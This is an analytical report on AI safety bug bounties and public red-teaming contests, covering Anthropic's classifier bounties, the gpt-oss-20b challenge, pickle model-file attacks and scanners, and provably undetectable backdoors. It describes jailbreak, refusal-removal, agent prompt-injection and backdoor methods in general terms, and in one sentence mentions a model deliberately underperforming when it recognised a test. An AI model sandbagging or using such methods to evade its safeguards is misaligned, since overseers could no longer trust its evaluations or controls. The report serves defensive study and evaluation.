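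A prompt injection qualifies for OpenAI's bounty only if it works at least half the time. This keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it doesn't account for how many people an attacker can reach. If 1,000 agents read a web page with an injection that works 5% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack about 50 of them.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, hosted on HackerOne, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. A jailbreak that unlocked only chemical or nuclear information would not qualify. Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters. The program has no closing date, which suits a product that keeps changing. Anthropic grades reports at its sole discretion, so researchers who disagree with a grade have little basis for appeal.

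Bounties for jailbreaks used to be rarer. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven developers in July 2025, it found that only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had nothing comparable.

### An invited test and a public one

Anthropic has published fairly detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that read what the user types and what the model writes, and block whatever looks dangerous. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

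For the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a top prize of $15,000. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

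None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed more than five. One report looked universal at first, but only because the surrounding software kept sending text briefly after the filter flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this against the filter, though a real attacker could have exploited the delay.

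The filters in this test were also far too strict for a real product. They refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and refusing more requests makes a model harder to jailbreak.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own announcement, reports that nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic called borderline.

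| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four entrants, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The public attackers succeeded with fewer total hours than the invited ones, although the estimate for the invited bounty is so uncertain (3,242 to 7,417 hours) that the two totals could be about equal. The count of 339 may also leave out people who failed the first question, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing it.

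Feedback was probably their biggest advantage. They could see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, so they could keep adjusting an attempt until it passed. Invited researchers had to submit a report and usually got one retry. Anthropic points out that a criminal would have neither kind of feedback and could check an answer only by trying to follow it.

The target had probably become easier too. By then, Sharma and colleagues had built a less restrictive version of the filters for chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The demo was also about chemical weapons, which suggests that it used a similar version. A single trick is also more likely to work on eight questions from one field than on ten from several. Finally, anyone could enter, including people Anthropic might have turned down.

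Luck may account for some of the difference. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time (8% if the borderline case counts as a second jailbreak). The first result was therefore weaker evidence than it might seem after thousands of hours of testing, even before allowing for the 44% refusal rate.

### Testing the newer filters

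Anthropic kept redesigning the filters and running bounties on them, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters and classes an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
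|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks while flagging only 0.05% of real traffic. This result is much more impressive than that of the first invited bounty because a model with these filters would be practical to use.

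It is less clear that the production version is harder to break than the others. Its rate of high-risk attacks was the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on a single attack. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third version's rate, one or none would occur nearly half the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, but people build on their earlier attempts, so the bounty gives even less reason to rank the production version above the third.

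No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result alone would have made the filter look more secure than it was.

### Who decides what counts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards so that the public can use it. SecurityWeek reported that participants in a bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak before the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models because Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

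The jailbreak from Amazon wasn't universal. It got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) classes this as minor because every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but customers still lost the model for more than two weeks over a kind of flaw that a search for universal jailbreaks isn't designed to find.

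Anthropic then opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings run from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and depend on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no more ability than existing tools do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

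Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but today the same answer would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The principle is sound, but it makes the rating depend on a comparison with other tools. Anthropic made that comparison itself for the Amazon finding, though it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

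Anthropic also rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, the company concluded that some outputs came from a different model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Without the full outputs, outsiders can't easily judge which side was right.

### A bounty that covers many developers

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, accepts reports of flaws in many companies' models. It publishes its scoring systems and discloses some of the flaws. Of 31 disclosed flaws that 0DIN lists in a guide to its site, 29 affect more than one model. A company's private bounty handles such shared flaws badly, because a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn the company's competitors.

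0DIN tests new models against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. While Fable 5 was suspended, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model, and wrote of such safeguards: "The door keeps closing. It just never latches." All 11 could be narrow, so the announcement doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. 0DIN sells a scanner and a threat feed to companies worried about jailbreaks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise a high count, just as developers have a reason to emphasise a low one.

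### What critics and companies say

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports when the author checked, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI defines flaws narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

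Anthropic's payments also look modest per hour of work. About $3,000 of the $95,000 paid in the first invited bounty went to survey responses, and the rest comes to roughly $19 per estimated hour. The public challenge paid about $15 per hour, all of it to four entrants. Skilled attackers have other options, such as the security company Gray Swan's contests for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the prizes at $300,000.

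The forum post also calls OpenAI's 50% rule far too strict, since a rare failure can still do great harm. This objection is right in principle but somewhat overstated. OpenAI applies the rule only to prompt injection and data theft, and the post itself quotes another rule that accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high. A researcher who reports one of these attacks has to show that the result wasn't a fluke, which could take hundreds of attempts if the failure occurs once in a hundred.

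The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first test set universal jailbreaks as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial successes, and nearly all of the $95,000 must have gone to them. It also has an argument for emphasizing universal jailbreaks. If making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is only 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help. Someone who already knew eight of the steps would have a 36% chance of getting the other two right.

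Companies have practical reasons for vetting. When Anthropic started its programme in 2024, it said a small invited group would let it refine its processes and give researchers timely feedback. Free access to a powerful model also attracts people who want it for purposes other than testing. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they excluded users whom the filters rarely blocked, because some of them might not have been attacking the filters. But vetting can also exclude people who would find serious flaws. The public challenge of 2025, which was open rather than vetted, was the test that produced a universal jailbreak.

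Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, and publishing the test questions could spoil them for later rounds. These reasons for secrecy are weaker once a jailbreak stops working, but Anthropic's participants still need permission to disclose it. The reasons hardly apply to the numbers of participants, hours and rejected reports. Anthropic published most of these figures for the first invited bounty and the public challenge, apparently without making its filters easier to break.

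### How much a clean result is worth

A valid report proves that a flaw exists, but an absence of reports is much harder to interpret. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the production version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. By the reasoning used earlier for AIUC-1's clean tests, this gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of attack. At that rate, ten people working full-time for two weeks would have about a 75% chance of finding one. The true rate could be far lower, but showing that would require more hours of testing.

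Even this limit applies only to attackers like those in the bounty. The experts who broke the third version had better tools and perhaps more skill, and a criminal group might value a working jailbreak at far more than $35,000. A longer bounty with the same people and reward wouldn't remove the uncertainty about how well such attackers would do.

OpenAI has published the reward and most of the rules for its biology bounty, but readers can't calculate the limit because the July announcement didn't include the number of researchers, hours or attempts.

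## Public testing of models anyone can download

Anyone can test gpt-oss-20b without OpenAI's permission, whereas OpenAI vets everyone who applies to its biology bounty. The company released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b as open-weight models on 5 August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, gpt-oss-20b runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. A student can therefore attack it at home without an account that OpenAI could close.

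Having the weights also makes results easier to repeat. A company can change a hosted model or its filters at any time, and outsiders may never learn why a jailbreak stopped working. A downloaded model stays the same, so with the same software, settings and random seed, it should give the same answer to a prompt each time, although small differences in set-up can change the answer.

Anyone can also examine the internal activity of an open-weight model, whereas METR has to negotiate for each kind of access to a closed one.

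Attackers get the same advantages. They can practise in private for as long as they like, no monitoring system will block them for suspicious requests, and they don't have to run the developer's filters. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models depend mainly on internal safeguards, which an attacker can alter.

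### OLMo at DEF CON

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a very open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

A hacker had to show that OLMo departed from its documentation, so a bad output alone didn't count. The documentation therefore had to contain claims that someone could contradict. Benchmark scores weren't enough, because they don't show what a model is for. The organisers wrote a new model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a separate filter called WildGuard would stop the harmful ones.

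The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. They asked whether a flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and violated the documentation. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so hackers couldn't submit only the failures. This proved useful, since spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Suppose the card had included a promise that WildGuard would stop 95% of harmful requests (an invented figure). One request that got through would prove very little, because the promise allows 5 in 100 to get through. If 20 out of 100 varied requests got through, the promise would almost certainly be false. But the hacker would need to show all 100, including the 80 that WildGuard stopped.

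At first, most of the hackers sent in single prompts that had produced a harmful answer, because one working attack is usually enough in ordinary software security. The judges soon had far too many of these reports. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument that needs its own small peer review. Reviewing 200 reports one at a time over two eight-hour days would leave less than five minutes for each. The judges began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they gave another example of a known weakness.

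During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 reward for evidence of a systematic flaw. The small reward encouraged people to continue, but it also made jailbreaks worth mass-producing, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges at first rejected his single prompts. He benefited from the $50 reward, then was frustrated again when the payments for jailbreaks ended. He learned to build a systematic case and earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid.

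The judges also found a mistake in their own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of automatically inserting a refusal as it should have. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see the setting. Many of their reports were at least partly a result of this setup, so they may not apply to someone who runs OLMo with a stricter filter. Results from IBM's bounty for Granite and Guardian also depend on how the model and filter are combined.

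Most hackers at the event used a simple web interface and had few tools for automating attacks or exploiting access to the weights. OLMo was one of the most open models available, but they tested it much as outsiders would test a closed one.

The organisers changed the documentation during the event. After a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, they soon updated the model card to exclude legal advice from the model's uses. Another Allen Institute document already excluded it, but participants hadn't seen that document. The model could still give legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think the new wording substantially reduces the risk among responsible users, which seems optimistic for anyone who doesn't read model cards. They left the jailbreaks to be addressed in the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

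### The contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI launched a much larger contest on the day it released gpt-oss-20b. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, and offered $500,000 in prizes, to be split equally among ten winners. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. The judges included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

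The rules prevented some of the trouble at DEF CON. According to *Red-Teaming Challenge*, a listing of the contest, each team could submit up to five distinct issues, with a reproducible report for each, and had to upload its findings as datasets. A team therefore gained nothing by sending in hundreds of similar prompts.

One winning entry, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, compared the model alone with the same model working as an agent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how the team chose 50 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench test and kept the 38 that gpt-oss-20b refused when asked directly. Holistic AI (2025) reports that one type of attack succeeded 67% of the time against the agent and never against the model alone. The team ran the model at a low reasoning level, which may have weakened its defences. Holistic AI also sells tools for governing agents.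 Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a chatbot's test results will hold once it can use tools.

Charles Ye and Jasmine C. used the weights more directly, examining the model's internal activity to learn why a jailbreak they had found worked. The model was treating the attacker's text as its own reasoning about policy. According to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the jailbreak also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Other recognised entries examined weaknesses in safeguards that rely on reasoning, and signs that the model deliberately underperformed when it recognised a test.

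The contest identified kinds of failure but wasn't designed to measure how common each one is. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A company deciding whether to use gpt-oss-20b could learn from the contest what to test for, but it would still have to run the tests on its own system.

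The contest produced datasets, reports and code that other researchers could use, and it ended with a symposium where fifteen teams presented their work. ndurner's account of the symposium mentions no repaired version of the model.

OpenAI, Google and the engineering association IEEE held another contest in 2026, using models from the gpt-oss and Gemma families. Its main prize fund was smaller, at $240,000, but it required stronger evidence. Entrants submitted programs that searched for attacks, and the organisers replayed every finding from a clean start, as pilkwangkim explains in *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*. An attack that worked only once, by luck, would probably have earned nothing.

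### Estimating what nobody has found

A contest shows how many flaws people found, but a user also wants to know how many they missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching another sample. If many animals in the second sample have marks, the population is probably small. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how software engineers use the same method to estimate the number of defects.

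Suppose group A finds 40 flaws in a model, group B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Group B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The groups know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 to find.

This is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It can be biased when the numbers are small, and a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman lowers it to about 97 here. The uncertainty is much larger than the correction, with a 95% range of roughly 64 to 129 even if every assumption holds.

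The main assumption, that all flaws are equally easy to find, is clearly false for models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a contest in March and April 2026 that also used gpt-oss-20b. Before comparing entries, the organisers ran one basic attacker against one basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded.

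When some flaws are easy to find, both groups find many of the same ones, and the large overlap makes the estimated total too low. The next table uses invented numbers to split the flaws in the earlier example into easy and hard ones.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A finds | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Group B finds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Both find | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Overlap estimate | 40 | 100 | 100 |
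| True number | 40 | 100 | 140 |

The estimate is correct for the easy flaws and the hard ones separately, but it misses 40 flaws for the two together. The groups would see only the last column and couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

The estimate is even further off if the model has flaws that neither group could find. Suppose another 500 appear only when the model works as an agent, and both groups tested it as a chatbot. Their lists and the overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100.

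More capable testers help only if they are good at finding different things. *GPT-Red* (2026) compared two automated attackers on data-theft tasks. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only the specialised attacker kept making progress on the hard ones. Comparing their successes would therefore reveal a lot about the easy tasks and very little about the rest. Human testers also read about the same published jailbreaks, which makes their findings overlap more.

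Research on software inspections found the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using Chapman's method with two inspectors, but they were mainly asking whether it could help a team decide to inspect again. In their simulations, it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A rough estimate can be good enough for that decision, because an estimate of 42 undiscovered flaws is a good reason to keep testing even if it is probably too low.

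A model's flaws are also hard to count, because they can't be traced to a faulty line of code, which usually lets programmers agree on whether they have found the same bug. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The organisers had removed duplicates from that total, but only exact copies aimed at the same model and behaviour, so attacks that differed by one word were counted separately. The total could therefore reflect thousands of flaws or a few dozen.

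In the example, if judges counted similar attacks as the same flaw, the overlap might rise from 12 to 20, which would lower the estimate to 60 even if the lists stayed the same length. If they drew finer distinctions, the overlap might fall to 6 and the estimate would rise to 200. False reports can also distort the estimate. If 10 of group B's 30 flaws weren't real, the correct estimate would be 67.

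An earlier Gray Swan contest shows how a perfect overlap can mislead. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. The top five testers in Gray Swan's final ranking tied at 924 "breaks" each, exactly 42 per model, so they had probably broken everything on the organisers' list. If so, the estimate would be 924 × 924 / 924 = 924, correctly indicating that nothing was left to find on the list, even though the models had other weaknesses.

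OpenAI's contest could easily have produced the opposite error, an estimate that was too high. Teams could submit only five issues and had good reason to choose unusual ones, so their entries would probably overlap less than if they had reported everything they found. The method works better when an organiser asks a few groups to search separately, report everything and agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw.

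### Why finding a flaw doesn't fix it

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user at once after Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-20b, because it has no control over copies on other people's computers. It can publish a better model and ask people to switch. Honest users may eventually switch, but someone who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep the old file. The attacker can also learn about the flaw from the public report meant to help fix it.

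An improved version may not stay safe either, because anyone with the weights can remove its tendency to refuse by training it a little more or editing it directly. The dangerous knowledge is then accessible again. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether developers could delete the knowledge itself. A useful method would have to work after a test had revealed a dangerous ability, survive attempts to undo it and leave the model's legitimate skills intact. None of the methods met all three requirements. The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so they don't directly measure how well deletion would work on knowledge of biological weapons, for example.

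Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that current defences make models somewhat safer but don't eliminate the harmful knowledge acquired in their original training. Many of these defences assume that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, when the attacker may only need to draw out that existing knowledge. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that reduced the success of both kinds of attack but doesn't rule them out.

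*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined the removal of refusals from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, compared each model with its predecessor, and found that the newer models were "not uniformly" more resistant. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer version is more resistant, and has to look for a test of that version.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites research showing that even harmless further training can make a model less safe. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its own customer service records might weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

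A report on an open-weight model should identify the exact files, the surrounding software and the settings. A reported flaw remains in those files permanently, so the finding lasts longer than one about a hosted model, which could change next week. A clean result stops applying as soon as someone retrains the model or turns off its filter, and it can't rule out a backdoor that somebody added to another copy.

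### What defenders gain

A company that runs an open-weight model can repair some flaws itself by adding a filter, retraining the model or restricting its tools, without waiting for the developer. With a closed model, it would depend on the developer for any change to the model itself. Running an open-weight model also lets the company keep sensitive data on its own computers.

Open models also let defenders compare their work. The contest in *Adaptive Adversaries* attracted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all using gpt-oss-20b, so a difference between models could not explain why one defence did better than another against the same attackers. A hosted model could change during such a contest.

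OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content against a policy. At a hackathon described by ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools, 75 participants tried different policies, connected the model to existing systems and tested it against jailbreaks. Attackers can also study the model, but a small company that couldn't have built its own safeguard may still be better protected with it.

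Research on open-weight models can also help people who never download one. Ye and Jasmine C. could explain their jailbreak because they could look inside gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI could then address the same weakness in o4-mini for all its users at once. That kind of fix can be difficult with an open-weight model.

Whether the benefits of public testing outweigh the risks depends largely on what the model could do without its safeguards. Public testing probably helps defenders more than attackers if the worst result is an offensive answer. But if the model could give serious help with a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, a single flaw could outweigh hundreds of useful reports. The developer has to test for this capability before release, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

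## Finding flaws in open-source AI software and model files

An open-weight model can expose a company to attack before anyone queries it. A flaw in the software that runs the model could let an attacker into the company's network, and with some file formats, opening the model file can run an attacker's program. The weights may also contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Bounty hunters have long looked for flaws in software, and scanners can catch many malicious files. For some backdoors, however, there is a mathematical proof that no practical test can find them.

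### How Huntr paid for flaws in AI software

The bounty platform Huntr focused on open-source AI software from 2023, when the security company Protect AI bought it, until mid-2026. Under its *Participation Guidelines*, a researcher filed a private report with a working demonstration of the flaw. Huntr then invited the project's maintainers to confirm or reject the report. If they didn't answer, Huntr's staff decided within 45 days. A confirmed flaw earned the researcher a bounty and could get a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Huntr also paid maintainers for fixing flaws. It scheduled each report for publication after 90 days, though maintainers could ask for more time.

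*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) collected 6,427 Huntr reports, some on AI projects and some on the general software the platform used to cover. The table compares its severity ratings for AI software with those in *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), which sampled 240 Huntr reports from 2020 to March 2024, and with those in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

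| Severity | AI software on Huntr | Huntr sample, 2020–2024 | NVD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1% | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| Medium | 25.7% | 39.2% | 60.7% |
| High or critical | 72.2% | 50.0% | 24.6% |

AI software looks far more dangerous than other software in this comparison, but Huntr's bounty rules probably explain part of the difference. Huntr asked researchers to consider whether attackers were likely to exploit a flaw and whether it affected many users. Bounties also tend to rise with severity, so researchers have little reason to spend time on minor flaws.

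Maintainers had fixed only 50.5% of the severity-rated flaws in AI software, compared with 99.7% of those in other software. The reports on other software were older, so maintainers had had longer to fix the flaws, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Reviews of the AI reports took 85.7 days on average.

Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers for AI flaws were missing from the NVD, which many security tools use to warn people about the software they run. A company could therefore be running a version of AI software with a published, unfixed flaw and receive no warning.

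### Why opening a model file can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. The instructions can fetch a function from other software on the computer and run it. Developers use this to rebuild parts of a model, but an attacker can use it to steal data or delete files during loading. The model may still work normally afterwards.

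Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats because they hold only data in a fixed layout, with no place for a malicious publisher to put instructions for the computer to run. The program that reads the file can still have ordinary bugs. Huntr's *New top bounty* offers up to $3,000 for flaws involving these and other formats, compared with $1,500 for pickle. The programme is still open.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 9.3% of them, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the files. The most popular of these came from IBM's Granite account and had 2.6 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues inspected all 685 by hand and found nothing malicious.

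### What the file scanners miss

Scanners read a file's instructions without running them. ModelScan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, Fickling flags anything that isn't on a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. All three have trouble with functions that an attacker would want but that may also have legitimate uses. Among the pickle files Qin and colleagues collected, Hugging Face had labelled 21 "unsafe", and all of them turned out to be harmless.

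Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that traces how a model file would use each suspicious function and has a language model judge whether that use looks malicious. They compared it with older scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
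| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The two right-hand columns cover only the files that each scanner could process. Every older scanner failed to process the same seven of the 92 malicious files, so PickleScan's perfect score leaves out at least those seven. Such failures do no harm if a company rejects any file its scanner can't process. But *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face had labelled some malicious files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format.

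False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious (a hypothetical figure) and DITTO caught them all, it would also flag about 70 harmless files. PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900 harmless files, and few security teams would investigate them all carefully.

DITTO's result is impressive, but its creators also assembled the test, and zero misses in 92 files is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The result also depends heavily on which language model acts as the judge. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

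*PickleBall* (2025) describes a loader that permits only the functions a particular kind of model should need. The loader blocked all 84 malicious files in its test, while the scanners ModelScan and ModelTracer missed 9 and 40 of them. But it also refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

ModelShield, a tool that watches what a file does as it runs, raised no false alarms on the same collection but missed 37 malicious files, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). Many of these did nothing malicious during the test. At least one harmless model in the collection is mislabelled as malicious, so small differences between scanners' results may not reflect real differences in accuracy.

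A company can avoid most of this risk by accepting only Safetensors or GGUF files. If it has to use a pickle file, it can load it on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.

### What a signature adds

A signature, such as IBM's on Granite, shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. The publisher calculates a checksum from the files and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This protects users from an attacker who takes over a download site and replaces the files.

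A digital signature is calculated the same way whether a file is safe or dangerous, so a publisher can sign a pickle file containing malware, or weights with a backdoor, and the signature will be valid. An attacker who gets into a publisher's release system, as happened to LiteLLM, might be able to sign malicious files in the publisher's name.

Signatures are more useful when combined with other checks. If an auditor examines a model and records its checksum, a user can confirm that the downloaded copy is the one the auditor examined.

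### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Even a signed Safetensors file can contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. For example, a bank might hire a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor could train the model to approve any application with a certain pattern of tiny changes, and sell that pattern to applicants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that a bank that hires a contractor to build a model for screening loan applications may have no practical way of detecting a backdoor in it. The contractor builds the model so that a valid digital signature hidden in an application triggers the backdoor. Ordinary applications don't contain one, so the model processes them normally. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge the contractor's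 signature.

More precisely, let T be any black-box test that runs in a reasonable time. The theorem limits how differently T can respond to a clean model and a backdoored one:

|P(T flags the clean model) − P(T flags the backdoored model)| ≤ ε(λ)

Here λ is the security level, which rises with the length of the contractor's key, and ε(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ. With a long enough key, T does essentially no better than guessing. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

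This version of the theorem covers black-box testing, and someone with the weights might spot the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for models that learn on top of a set of random numbers. The contractor tampers with how those numbers are chosen, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. But this result applies to particular training methods for relatively simple classifiers, and it doesn't show that every large language model could hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights.

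Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers purely through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender who has the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

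Kaneko's result is most reassuring to a developer worried about poisoned data from the internet. It is less helpful to someone downloading a stranger's model, because the stranger may have written a backdoor directly into the weights, which the proof doesn't cover. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have at the start. The proof is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

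### How well backdoor scanners work

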